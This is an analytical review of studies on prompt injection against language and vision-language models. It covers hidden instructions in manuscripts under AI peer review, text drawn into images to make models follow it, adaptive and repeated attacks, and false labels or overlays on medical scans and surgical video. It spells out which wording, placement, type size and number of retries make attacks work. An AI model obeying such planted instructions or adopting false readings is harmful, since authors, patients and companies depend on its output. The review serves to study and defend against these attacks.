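In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, the medical researchers Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) asked four models to accept or reject 180 manuscripts, then hid an instruction to recommend the opposite. The models changed their recommendation in 608 of 720 cases, or 84%. But they had accepted most manuscripts at first, so most of the instructions asked for rejection, which no author would want. When the instruction asked for acceptance, the recommendation changed in 58 of 77 cases, or 75%. Each condition was run only once, so some of those recommendations might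 have changed on a second try without the instruction. The manuscripts were Word files, so the results don't show what a PDF service would pass to the model.

Tomazini and colleagues then instructed the models in the user prompt to disregard any such recommendation in the manuscript and report it. DeepSeek-V3 reported the hidden text in 61% of manuscripts but changed its recommendation in 99%. Claude Opus 4 reported it in almost all of them but still changed its recommendation in 39%. A reviewer who reads the whole response would see a warning in many of these cases, but a program that takes only the recommendation would miss it.

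Hidden instructions can affect the substance of a review as well as its verdict. In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) deliberately added flaws to a urology paper. Under a neutral request, three older models never recommended acceptance without the hidden text and nearly always did with it. The share of reviews that identified all the flaws fell from 18.9% to 8.5%. All the versions came from one paper, so the 30 repetitions per condition show that the effect was consistent for that paper but don't show that it would occur with others.

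The user's request can limit the effect of hidden instructions. In Lin's informal test, the instructions made no difference when the user asked specifically for critical comments. Choi and colleagues had less success with a strict request. Two of the three models they tested still recommended acceptance every time, and the third recommended minor revisions with inflated scores.

None of these experiments involved an editor's decision. For a hidden instruction to get a weak paper published, a reviewer has to upload the file, the service has to pass on the hidden text and the model has to obey it. The reviewer has to submit the resulting review largely unchanged, and the editor has to trust it over the other reviews. The ICML test shows that the steps through submission of the review do happen. It is still unknown how often an editor then accepts a paper that would otherwise have been rejected.

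## Measuring the effect of page settings, wording and repeated attempts

In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B added the attacker's line for none of 90 documents sent as page images. In another, the researchers reworded the instruction and moved it, and the model added the line for more than half of the same documents, again sent as page images. The same two changes lowered GPT-5-nano's rate for plain text from 82% to about 20%.

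Both results are valid for the conditions that produced them. The success rate depends on how the page looks, how the attacker phrased the instruction and how many tries the researchers allowed. Changing any of these can shift the rate by tens of percentage points.

### Type size, blur and rotation

The most detailed measurements of page settings come from the network company Cisco. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) gave four models 1,000 harmful requests from a public collection, both as typed text and as pictures of black text on white. They tried twelve type sizes. At one readable size, they also added blur or noise, rotated the text, and changed its contrast and colours. The table shows how often the models' answers contained harmful information.

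| Model | Typed text | Picture, readable sizes | Picture, smallest type | Picture, heavy blur | Picture, rotated 30° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 5.7–7.7% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 16.4–21.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 8.3% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 72.6–75.5% | 15.0% | 26.7% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 41.4–48.2% | 23.9% | 25.2% | 24.9% |

Type size mattered up to the point where the models could read the text, and hardly at all beyond it. Halving the contrast changed no model's rate by more than about three points. Rotation cut the rate by roughly half for three of the models and made no difference to GPT-4o. (The paper describes Claude as relatively stable under rotation, but its rate fell from 18.0% to 8.3%. That is only ten points, but more than half.)

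Small differences in these results don't mean much, because Qwen's rate went from 48.2% to 43.4% when the researchers repeated the test with the same unaltered pictures and type size.

The researchers also propose a warning signal that takes little computation. Software called an embedding model can convert both a text and a picture into a series of numbers, and the distance between the two shows how closely the picture resembles the text. Across the twelve type sizes, a smaller distance went with a higher success rate, with correlations of −0.71 to −0.93. However, much of this seems to come from the difference between illegible and legible type. For Claude and one of the two embedding models, the correlation is −0.73 over all twelve sizes. Without the two smallest sizes, it is about +0.8, so among readable pictures a larger distance went with a higher success rate.

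Balakrishnan and colleagues call these attacks prompt injections, but their experiment is closer to a jailbreak test. In the typed message, they told the model to follow the instructions in the picture, so those instructions didn't conflict with a trusted task. They counted a harmful answer as a success, so the rates largely reflect how often each model refused. GPT-4o's rate of 7.7% therefore doesn't show how often an instruction on an invoice would work. For the three commercial models, the researchers also switched off the providers' safety filters, which many companies would leave on.

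Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues note further limitations in a Cisco blog post about the study. They tested four models on one main collection of requests and used a single plain style, so other fonts, layouts, colours or surroundings could change the results. Their judge, GPT-4o, counted an answer as a success if it gave any useful harmful detail, even alongside warnings. A stricter rule would presumably have given lower success rates.

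### Page settings when the user has asked for something else

Chen and colleagues varied similar settings in an actual injection test. The user asked a question about a document image, and the attack succeeded only if the model made exactly the tool call the attacker wanted. The researchers had tuned their adaptive attacks with the original settings.

| Change to the image | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
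| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Instruction moved (three other positions) | 0–14% | 1–18% | 36–63% |
| Smallest type | 5% | 7% | 76% |
| Lowest contrast | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| Strong JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Resolution halved, then restored | 4% | 25% | 57% |

On Gemini, text that nearly matched the colour of the page worked almost as well as the original, and a clerk checking the invoice could easily miss it. Testing only GPT-5.5 or Claude would suggest that faint text is harmless. The position of the instruction mattered for all three models, though an attacker who tuned the wording for another position or for small print might see a smaller drop in success than these figures show.

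In Liu and colleagues' experiments with Qwen, larger type and higher resolution each raised the rate of replaced answers by more than 25 percentage points. Larger type added less when the resolution was already high. A company could therefore make this attack less effective by sending Qwen coarser images, but Qwen's answers would also become less accurate. Without any attack, its F1 score for answering questions was 42.21 at the coarsest setting and 48.72 at the default.

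Lower resolution isn't always safer, either. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) describes an attack that works mainly when a system shrinks images drastically. The attack's average success rate across four models was 41 percentage points lower at the second-smallest image size tested than at the smallest, and every model's rate was below 11% at the two largest sizes. A company that reduced image resolution to stop small-print attacks could make this one more likely to work.

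Photographs add conditions that a drawn page doesn't have. In *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of instructions seen through wearable cameras, distance had the strongest effect of the factors tested, and placement in the scene also had an effect. If suppliers' invoices reach the clerk as phone photographs, a test on clean exported pages may give quite different rates from a test on photographs.

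The setting in which text appears can also affect an injection's success, even when the words stay the same. When Zhang and colleagues drew documents inside a mock page of search results instead of on a plain white background, the success rate of injections fell by 6 to 8 percentage points on three models. They suggest that a familiar frame may lead a model to treat the text as content rather than as an instruction, but they didn't test that explanation separately.

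### Wording, placement and what the model has to write

Liu and colleagues compared three wordings of the instruction to replace Qwen's answer. One beat the generic version by 18 to 30 percentage points in both plain text and page images, for two kinds of question. Another worked as well as this one in plain text but was the worst of the three in page images, so a tester who picks the most successful wording in a text experiment and draws it on a page may be using a weak attack. Moving the instruction within the document also changed the success rate for images. Repeating it raised the success rate for changed formats by 24 points but hardly affected the rate for added lines.

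The text the attacker wants in the answer also matters. In the next table, this target was either an ordinary phrase or a random string of the same length, and an attack succeeded only if the model copied it exactly and put it in the right place.

| Model and instruction | Ordinary phrase, text → image | Random string, text → image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, added line | 73.89% → 51.11% | 87.22% → 59.44% |
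| Qwen3-VL-8B, replaced answer | 79.44% → 80.56% | 95.56% → 73.33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, added line | 80.56% → 25.56% | 92.78% → 51.11% |
| GPT-5-nano, changed format | 33.89% → 2.24% | 55.00% → 2.26% |

Page images gave Qwen no protection against replaced answers when the target was an ordinary phrase, but seemed to give 22 points of protection when it was a random string, mostly because Qwen miscopied the string. For Gemini's added lines, the gap between text and images was smaller with the random string than with the phrase. No general correction converts a rate for one kind of target into a rate for the other.

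Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, tested natural photographs on GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model. Twelve wordings in conspicuous text succeeded in 73% to 100% of trials. The eight wordings that scored at least 90% averaged 95%, but in smaller type they averaged between 0% and 38%, depending on the size. When the researchers also tried to hide the text from people, the best result was 64%. The original wording, in the same colour and position, reached only 41%, so changing the wording alone added 23 points.

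These rates are high partly because the model received only the picture, with no user request to compete with the written instruction. Kimura and colleagues gave GPT-4V, a model from about the same time, a competing request, and their attack succeeded in 15.8% of cases. The high rates also seem to come from only about 20 photographs, since the 800 trials at each type size come to 100 per wording and the researchers ran each image five times.

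### From one attempt to eight

Many of these rates describe a single try with a fixed attack, but a real attacker can try again. For independent attempts, the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* again gives the chance of at least one success. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success (*p* = 0.05) and the attacker makes eight attempts (*k* = 8), that chance is 1 − 0.95⁸ = 1 − 0.663, or about 34%.

Attempts are rarely independent, though, mainly because some documents and instructions are harder for an attacker than others. Suppose a tester has 100 invoices on which an attack succeeds 5% of the time on average. The (invented) results after eight attempts on each invoice depend on what lies behind the average:

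| Chance of success per attempt | Invoices with at least one success in eight attempts |
| --- | --- |
| 5% on every invoice | 34% |
| 10% on half of them, 0% on the rest | 28% |
| 100% on five of them, 0% on the rest | 5% |

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the mathematics behind this. The formula holds for any single problem with a constant chance of success, but the average success rate over many problems rises more slowly. Putting an average rate into the formula therefore gives an upper limit on the success rate for repeated tries with the same attack on the same documents.

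The result changes if the attacker uses a new document each time. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), which deals with jailbreaks, distinguishes these two cases and models each request as having its own chance of success. If each attempt uses a new request chosen at random, *p* should be the average chance of success. A supplier who sent eight invoices chosen at random from the tester's 100 would have about a 34% chance of at least one success in all three rows of the table.

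The difference can be large in practice. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tried five text-based attacks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports an average success rate of 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. The formula would have predicted nearly 100% with 25 attempts. Some of the attacker's goals must have been much harder to achieve than average.

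Repeated attempts can also be copies of one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports this fault in a jailbreak experiment. The stored responses were all genuine, but in one part of the experiment nothing in the setup varied between runs, so the responses there amounted to a single attempt repeated many times. Counting the distinct responses would reveal this. A tester who sends the same invoice eight times and gets eight identical answers has learned little more than from the first.

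Over repeated attempts, an automated judge's mistakes accumulate just as successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of failed attacks, the chance of at least one false success in eight failed attempts is about 8%. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2, an old open model, 50 harmful requests without any attack. It complied with none of them when asked once. When they asked 100 times, a simple check for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes. A language model acting as judge counted 50%, and an informal reading by one of the researchers gave about 42%. Repetition did reveal behaviour that a single test had missed, but more than half of the successes counted by the simple check were probably false.

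Nguyen and colleagues also found that the number of attempts could reverse a ranking. One jailbreak method succeeded on 64% of requests and another on 32%, but the first could generate up to 25 responses per request and the second only one. When both had at most five, the first fell to 16% and the second rose to 66%. (The researchers had also changed how the first method searched for wordings, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.)

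### Trying prepared wordings in turn

An attacker can change the wording between attempts. Liu and colleagues prepared 16 candidate wordings for each type of instruction. For each model and route, they ranked the candidates by how well they worked on 30 documents. They then tried the best ones in order on 60 other documents and counted a document as successfully attacked if any candidate produced an exact success.

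For Qwen, the gap between text and images for added lines shrank from 37 percentage points with one candidate to 3 with eight. Changed formats reached 100% with both text and images, and replaced answers showed no clear gap even with one candidate. Gemini's gap largely closed for added lines and changed formats, but not for replaced answers. GPT-5-nano's gap remained significant for all three instructions, however many candidates the researchers tried.

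Part of this narrowing comes simply from counting repeated attempts. If an attack worked on 60% of attempts as text and 30% as images, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in eight tries would be 99.9% for text and 94% for images. The gap would shrink from 30 points to 6 without any change in how readily the model follows instructions in images. This still matters to the clerk's company, because a supplier with eight chances would succeed nearly every time by either route. Because repeated attempts shrink the gap, GPT-5-nano's remaining gap is better evidence of protection than a gap measured with a single wording.

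These attacks are still fixed in the sense that nobody revised a candidate after seeing it fail on a particular document. But they use information about the model, since the researchers used earlier results to choose the order of the candidates. An attacker with access to the same model could prepare a list like this before sending the first invoice.

### Attacks revised after each failure

The formula for repeated attempts does not apply to an adaptive attack, because *p* changes as the attacker learns from the system's responses. In CAISI's tests on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used in development. The model had resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor,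 so testing only those attacks would have made it look far safer than it was.

Chen and colleagues found similar increases for images. Instructions in ordinary language, written once without revision, produced the attacker's tool call in 9% of cases on GPT-5.5, 0% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 18% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their adaptive attacks reached 47%, 47% and 85% respectively. Wordings that had worked in earlier attacks succeeded without revision in 75% of cases on Gemini but only 6% on GPT-5.5 and Claude, where nearly all of the increase came from revising the attack in response to the model.

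Each round of the attack tested 32 versions, and the researchers allowed up to 50 rounds, or 1,600 queries per case. The median successful attack on Claude needed 17 rounds, while half of the successful attacks on Gemini needed only one. A supplier can't normally send a company 1,600 invoices and read the system's replies, but anyone can buy access to the same commercial model and practise there. When Chen and colleagues reused their finished attacks on other documents with other questions, the success rate fell from 47% to 30% on GPT-5.5 and from 85% to 56% on Gemini. So an attacker who practises on a different invoice seems to keep about two thirds of the original success rate, at least if the model is the same.

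Success rates also depend on whether an attack was tuned as text or as an image. Zhang and colleagues used an automated method to tune attacks against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on their DirectInject benchmark. Attacks tuned for text succeeded in 92.9% of trials as text but in only 14.3% when drawn as images, while attacks tuned for images reached 56.1%. Testing a page-image system with attacks borrowed from text studies would therefore greatly understate its vulnerability. But with a different automated method on AgentDojo, attacks tuned for text and shown to GPT-5.4 mini as images succeeded more often than those tuned for images (21.3% against 4.0%), so it is worth trying both.

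### The pooled attacks of Zhang and colleagues

Zhang and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this kind, using two automated methods and seven experienced human testers, who worked for 144 hours in total at a cost of about $20,000. Of the 2,894 attacks the testers submitted, 386 worked on at least one model by at least one route. The researchers then replayed every successful attack from all three sources against six models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, as text and as images. They counted a combination of user task and attacker's goal as compromised if any of the replayed attacks worked.

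| Model | Text | Image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 97.8% |

None of the seven fixed wordings in the earlier experiment worked in images on Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, partly because the attacks were weak and partly because the models were resistant. Drawing text as images roughly halved the success of the fixed attacks on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but gave it almost no protection against the whole pool. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap between text and image attacks remained even after a determined search, with a text attack succeeding for nearly every combination and an image attack for fewer than one in ten.

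The rates for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 look as if images helped a little. The percentages correspond to 6 and 5 compromised combinations out of 42 for Claude, and 8 and 7 for GPT-5.5. One combination per model is too little to show any benefit. (An appendix gives the total as 45 for every model, but 11.9% isn't a possible share of 45.)

The attack effort differed between models. Human testers attacked four of them, but not Kimi-K2.6 or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The automated methods targeted Kimi-K2.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The only automated attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were therefore replays of attacks tuned for other models. These replays compromised no combination that the human attacks hadn't already compromised, but automated attacks aimed directly at the two models might have found more.

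The pool contains hundreds of attacks, so the chance that a given attack would succeed against Claude Opus 4.7 is probably much lower than 11.9%. However, the pool includes only the attacks that these testers and programs found, and adding new ones could raise the 11.9% but not lower it.

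## Reading the studies of medical images

GPT-4o missed 89% of the cancers in a set of medical images when Clusmann and colleagues added an instruction to call the organ healthy. That figure doesn't measure the effect of text in pictures alone, because GPT-4o missed 22% of the same cancers without any attack and a third of the injected instructions were in the typed message.

### Eighteen images of cancer

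The researchers used one image from each of 18 patients, with three images of each of six types: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopic images of the gut, and microscope slides of tumour tissue. Every image showed a highly suspicious lesion that a tissue examination had confirmed as cancer. Between June and September 2024, the researchers sent the images to four models with a request to describe each one and a template for the answer.

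The injected instruction was to name the organ but describe it as healthy. It appeared in the typed message, in the image itself, or in another image sent just before. A physician recorded whether each answer missed the lesion. An answer counted as harmless if it included a statement that the model was ignoring a lesion because of an instruction.

Each reported attack success rate in the table is the rise in the miss rate over the clean baseline.

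| Model | Missed without injection | Missed with injection | Reported attack success | Share of detectable lesions hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% | 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% | 86% |

The last column isn't in the paper. It divides the rise in misses by the share of lesions that the model found without an attack, on the assumption that an injection never helps a model find a lesion:

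share hidden = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / (1 − *m*₀),

where *m*₀ is the miss rate without injection and *m*₁ the miss rate with it. By subtraction, GPT-4o looks clearly more vulnerable than Reka Core. But Reka Core already missed 41% of lesions, so no attack could have added more than 59 points. Of the lesions each model would otherwise have reported, the attack hid about the same share.

These rates combine results for instructions placed in the typed message, in the scan itself, and in the preceding image. Instructions in the preceding image worked less often than those in the other two places, so the combined rates may understate the effect of writing on the scan.

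The researchers also compared conspicuous text with small text and with text that barely stood out from its background. The style made little difference to GPT-4o and Reka Core. Claude 3 Opus's miss rate fell from 69% to 14% with low-contrast text, which is odd, because its miss rate with no injection was 35%. The drop probably occurred because the styles appeared on different images. The researchers report 54 injected versions per model, enough for 18 images with three placements each but not for every style as well. If the styles did appear on different images, the low-contrast ones may have shown lesions that were easier to find.

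### Figures that don't add up

The paper reports 594 attacks, but the sample sizes it gives next to the miss rates are 81, 162, 162 and 104, which add up to only 509. The preprint helps to explain the gap. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models in Oncology*, used only nine liver images and made 297 attacks: 81 on each of three models and 54 on Reka Core. Doubling the images doubles these numbers:

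162 + 162 + 162 + 108 = 594.

The final paper therefore seems to give the preprint's sample size for Claude 3 Opus (81) instead of 162. The other four missing attacks are all on Reka Core and may be failed requests.

Claude 3 Opus's success rate has a similar problem. It is reported as 33%, but 70% minus 35% is 35%, and rounding can't explain a two-point difference. The 70% also appears in the preprint, so it may be another figure that nobody updated. A miss rate of about 68% would give the reported 33%.

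This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The miss rates under attack for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are also the same in both versions, although the second version had twice as many images. For those two models the subtraction works, so the matching rates may be a coincidence. The researchers published all the models' answers, so a reader could recalculate the rates. An error of two points wouldn't change the main finding, but a reader who wants to rank Claude 3 Opus against Claude 3.5 Sonnet should recalculate them first.

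### What the oncology experiment leaves open

The most serious gap is the lack of healthy images. Without an attack, a model that reported a lesion in every medical image would have had a perfect score, so the miss rates without an attack don't show that any of these models could tell cancer from healthy tissue. The rise in misses still shows that the instruction changed the answers. But the experiment couldn't test the opposite attack, which makes a model report cancer in a healthy patient and could lead to a needless biopsy.

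The researchers left out Gemini 1.5 because it refused to interpret radiology images. That is reasonable in a study of how models respond to an injection, but the results don't cover a hospital whose system sometimes refuses. Such a system would resist the attack on the images it refuses, but it would also be useless for interpreting them.

The physician who scored the answers was not blinded and could have known which ones came from an attack. It is usually clear whether an answer mentions a lesion, and biased scoring is very unlikely to have produced a rise of 67 points. Bias could matter more for small differences, such as those between text styles.

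The models also had no clinical system prompt. A medical product would normally have one, and its developer might use it to tell the model to distrust text in images, or might crop the image before the model receives it. One extra line in the system prompt stopped most of the attacks on GPT-4V in the experiment by Kimura and colleagues. A system prompt could also make the model more vulnerable, for instance by telling it to use the annotations on a scan.

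Clusmann and colleagues tested three simple defences: reminding the model to follow the highest ethical standards, having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer for signs of manipulation, and doing both. None of these helped Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical reminder reduced successful injections from 35 to 15 of 54 scenarios (64.8% to 27.8%).

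These two percentages are total miss rates, so they aren't comparable with Sonnet's 40% in the table, which has the miss rate without an injection subtracted. Sonnet missed 17% of lesions with no injection. If the reminder didn't change that rate, the attack added about 48 percentage points without the reminder and 11 with it. The researchers credit Anthropic's alignment training, which is possible, but they compared only four models and couldn't examine how any of them had been trained.

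### False readings on surgical video

*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to video. This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who created DirectInject. Jan Clusmann and Jakob Kather worked on both the oncology study and this one, so the surgical study isn't an independent check.

The researchers chose 100 public clips, mostly 30 seconds long, for eight tasks. In three tasks, the model had to say whether a sponge, a needle or a specimen bag was still inside the patient. In four others, it had to detect bleeding, detect a polyp, name the phase of an operation, or rate the surgeon's skill. In the last task, which used 30 of the clips, it had to judge whether a surgeon removing a gallbladder had exposed the right structures before cutting.

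The attack was a box that looked like the output of a detection system and gave a false result. It appeared in the corner of the video in the first frame, the last frame, the first half of the clip or all of it. In another condition, the researchers typed a false statement into the question instead. They ran every test three times in February 2026. The table shows how often the models answered correctly.

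| Model | No attack | Typed statement | First frame | Last frame | First half | Whole clip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 71% | 73% | 54% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 61% | 57% | 29% | 22% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 44% | 39% | 30% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 70% | 21% | 39% | 59% | 26% | 16% |

Given the number of options per question, random guessing would get about 40% of the answers right. Three of the models scored far below that when the box was on screen throughout, so the box must have steered their answers rather than just confused them.

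A 30-second clip usually had 750 frames, and altering only the first frame reduced Qwen's accuracy from 70% to 39%. Services often pass only some of a video's frames to the model, so in tests where altering a single frame had little effect, the model may never have received that frame.

The typed statements are a poor measure of injection by a third party because they were in the user's own message. It is reasonable for a model to rely on a surgeon's statement that the abdomen is clear.

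The percentages for Qwen leave out the responses that its provider's filter blocked, which were 7% of its outputs across all conditions. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had refused the radiology images in 2024, accepted every surgical clip.

### Bleeding in both directions

The correct answer was yes in all five yes-or-no tasks of the main experiment, the same weakness as in the oncology study. The researchers therefore added ten clips without bleeding to the ten with bleeding. The text in the box now contradicted what each clip showed.

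| Model | Correct on bleeding clips, clean → attacked | Correct on clips without bleeding, clean → attacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% → 77% | 90% → 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% → 57% | 73% → 20% |
| o4-mini-high | 80% → 50% | 97% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100% → 42% | 70% → 3% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives Qwen's clean accuracy on bleeding clips as 92%.)

The clean results show why the extra clips were needed. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen detected every case of bleeding but also reported bleeding in more than a quarter of the clips without it.

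Under attack, Qwen reported bleeding in 42% of the clips that showed it and 97% of those that didn't. Gemini 1.5 Pro also reported it more often in clips without bleeding, and o4-mini-high reported it equally often in both groups. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were still of some use for telling whether a clip showed bleeding.

Surgeons might notice a large box with a false result, so Zhang, Qadir and colleagues also tried two subtler overlays on the bleeding clips. One imitated a routine equipment reading, and the other was small red text.

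| Model | No attack | Standard box | Imitation reading | Small red text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 77% | 93% | 87% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 57% | 90% | 83% |
| o4-mini-high | 80% | 50% | 50% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100% | 42% | 58% | 88% |

The researchers conclude that these overlays caused clinically relevant losses on all the models. The evidence is convincing for the imitation reading on o4-mini-high and Qwen. But each percentage comes from about 30 answers on ten clips, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop to 93% amounts to two wrong answers. The researchers also infer from the overlays' appearance that a surgical team would have trouble spotting them, but they did not test this with surgeons.

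In another experiment, the models had to describe the colour, flow, source and amount of any blood before giving a verdict. These descriptions also became less accurate under attack, especially on flow and amount. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues take this as evidence that the overlay disrupts the model's perception of the scene and doesn't merely change the final answer. However, a model could also adopt the false result first and then write a description to match it, so the descriptions don't settle the question. Asking for descriptions didn't reliably improve accuracy under attack. Qwen's rose from 42% to 67%, but o4-mini-high's fell from 50% to 37%.

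### Instruction or misleading evidence?

The text in the oncology study contained instructions telling the models what to write. A box that reads "No bleeding detected" is false information instead, like a wrong bank account number on an invoice. A model that relies on it is still answering the surgeon's question.

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues describe prompt injection as input that conflicts with the actual prompt. But their box conflicts with the video, not with the question of whether any bleeding is visible. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, an overview for health systems, uses a narrower definition, in which the model interprets the attacker's input "as instructions rather than data". By that definition, most of the surgical results are better described as effects of misleading evidence. The boundary isn't perfectly sharp, since a model might take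 text that looks like system output as a cue for the answer it should give.

An injected order and a false reading are equally dangerous to the patient, but a model trained to ignore orders from third parties may still accept a false reading as true. Telling the model to ignore all text on the screen would also make it ignore true readings, some of which it may need.

False labels can also harm patients without an attacker. In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues studied the notes that pathologists write on microscope slides. At five German institutions, an average of 30% of cases had at least one slide with a pen mark, and two thirds of the marked slides had readable text. The researchers showed Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o 42 slides with a correct label, a wrong label or none. The models got 84% to 100% of the slides right when the label was correct,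 but all three got every slide wrong when the label was wrong.

Pathologists' notes are usually correct, so relying on them is often sensible. The same researchers therefore tested a much less credible cue, the logos of invented cancer centres. They asked the models which organ a tumour came from, using 30 slides of prostate and ovarian cancer. Without a logo, the models were right 18% to 43% of the time. Adding the logo of a centre for the correct cancer raised this to between 90% and 100%, while a logo for the other cancer lowered it to between 0% and 9%.

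Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues call these labels and logos "incidental prompt injections", but they contain no instructions. Telling the models to look only at the tissue barely helped, and accuracy with misleading text stayed below 7%. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the ethical reminder had helped in the earlier study, did not improve significantly. The researchers suggest that a model may detect something wrong with an order to call an obvious cancer healthy, whereas a label on a slide looks normal and raises no ethical issue.

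### What an attacker must already control

A patient's scan comes from a machine that a hospital or clinic operates, so an attacker has to get access to the file, or to the connection that carries it, before adding an instruction. A supplier needs no special access to put one in an invoice it writes itself.

Clusmann and colleagues reply that this is plausible. Hospitals often receive scans from outside practices, on unprotected discs or through servers with varying security. Hospitals would probably also send the images to an outside company's model, and a malicious browser extension could change the request on the way. The researchers name criminals, blackmailers, insiders and political actors as possible attackers. For surgery, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues identify the link between the endoscopy equipment and the model as a possible point of attack, especially if the model runs in the cloud.

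Those are believable weak points, but an attacker who controls them has other options. Someone who can edit a scan could replace it with a healthy patient's, and a browser extension that changes the request could presumably change the answer too. Adding a line of text is easier than faking tissue, though, and works without access to the model. So the experiments show that multimodal models give such an attacker one more easy way to do harm, but not that outsiders can easily gain the access they need.

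The attacker's position also determines whether the text has to be inconspicuous. If the attacker intercepts the video between the equipment and the model, the surgeons may still see the original on their own screen. They would then see the bleeding but not the added text, so even a huge false result could go unnoticed. To put the text on the surgeons' screen, the attacker would have to control the equipment that feeds it, and imitating a routine reading helps only in that case.

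Zhang, Qadir and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of how common such attacks are. In December 2024, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues wrote that malicious attacks could be considered hypothetical because no vision-language model was licensed as a medical device. They regard accidental labels as the far more realistic threat.

### Newer models and clinical software

Neither study appears to have been replicated exactly on models from 2026. The closest replication is *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare* (Shiroshima and Takemoto, 2025), which used the same arrangement of 18 cancer cases, three for each of the six image types. It reports attack success rates of 38% for the medical model MedGemma, 48% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% for GPT-5 and 69% for Claude 4.1 Opus.

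Shiroshima and Takemoto suggest that medical training makes a model more resistant, but they tested only one medical model, which is too few to show that. Their short published summary also doesn't report how often each model misses lesions without an attack. If they used the same subtraction as the oncology study, a model that already misses many lesions would get a lower attack success rate for that reason alone. They also tested pixel changes computed on other models. These succeeded in only 17% of cases on Claude 4.1 Opus, the model most vulnerable to written instructions.

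Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 through their ordinary web interfaces in April 2026. They used close-up images of 26 harmless moles and 26 melanomas, and added a small word in a corner that stated the opposite of the true diagnosis. Accuracy fell from 58–62% to 0–1.9%.

This is strong evidence that current models still adopt a false label, in both directions. It isn't evidence that they follow instructions in medical images, because the word wasn't an instruction. The models also had little else to go on, since without the word their accuracy was barely better than a coin toss and Gemini missed 22 of the 26 melanomas. The word changed every correct diagnosis except at most one by GPT-5.4, but the experiment can't show whether it would do the same on images that the models diagnose reliably. Since the word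 was always wrong, a model that copied it would score zero. Güler and colleagues describe the test as a worst case, in which the attacker already knows the diagnosis.

The researchers also found that asking again gave no warning of the error, because the models repeated the same wrong answer in 98% to 100% of cases and their stated confidence hardly fell. Putting the word in the file's metadata, where a person looking at the picture can't see it, worked as well as writing it on the image. The researchers couldn't determine how the web services passed the metadata on.

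*Coupled or Independent?* (Paul, Shovo and colleagues, 2026) includes a control that the other experiments lack. The study used 344 skin photographs and added text that called cancerous cases harmless and harmless cases cancerous. For comparison, it also tested neutral text of the same size in the same place. In the part of the system that looks up similar images, the false diagnoses pulled the results towards the false answer, while the neutral text had no detectable effect of this kind. The meaning of the words evidently mattered, not just the space they covered. Two parts of the system that used the same altered photograph also often agreed on the wrong answer, which may help explain why a second copy of the model was such a poor check in the oncology study. But this was a research system built from small, older open models.

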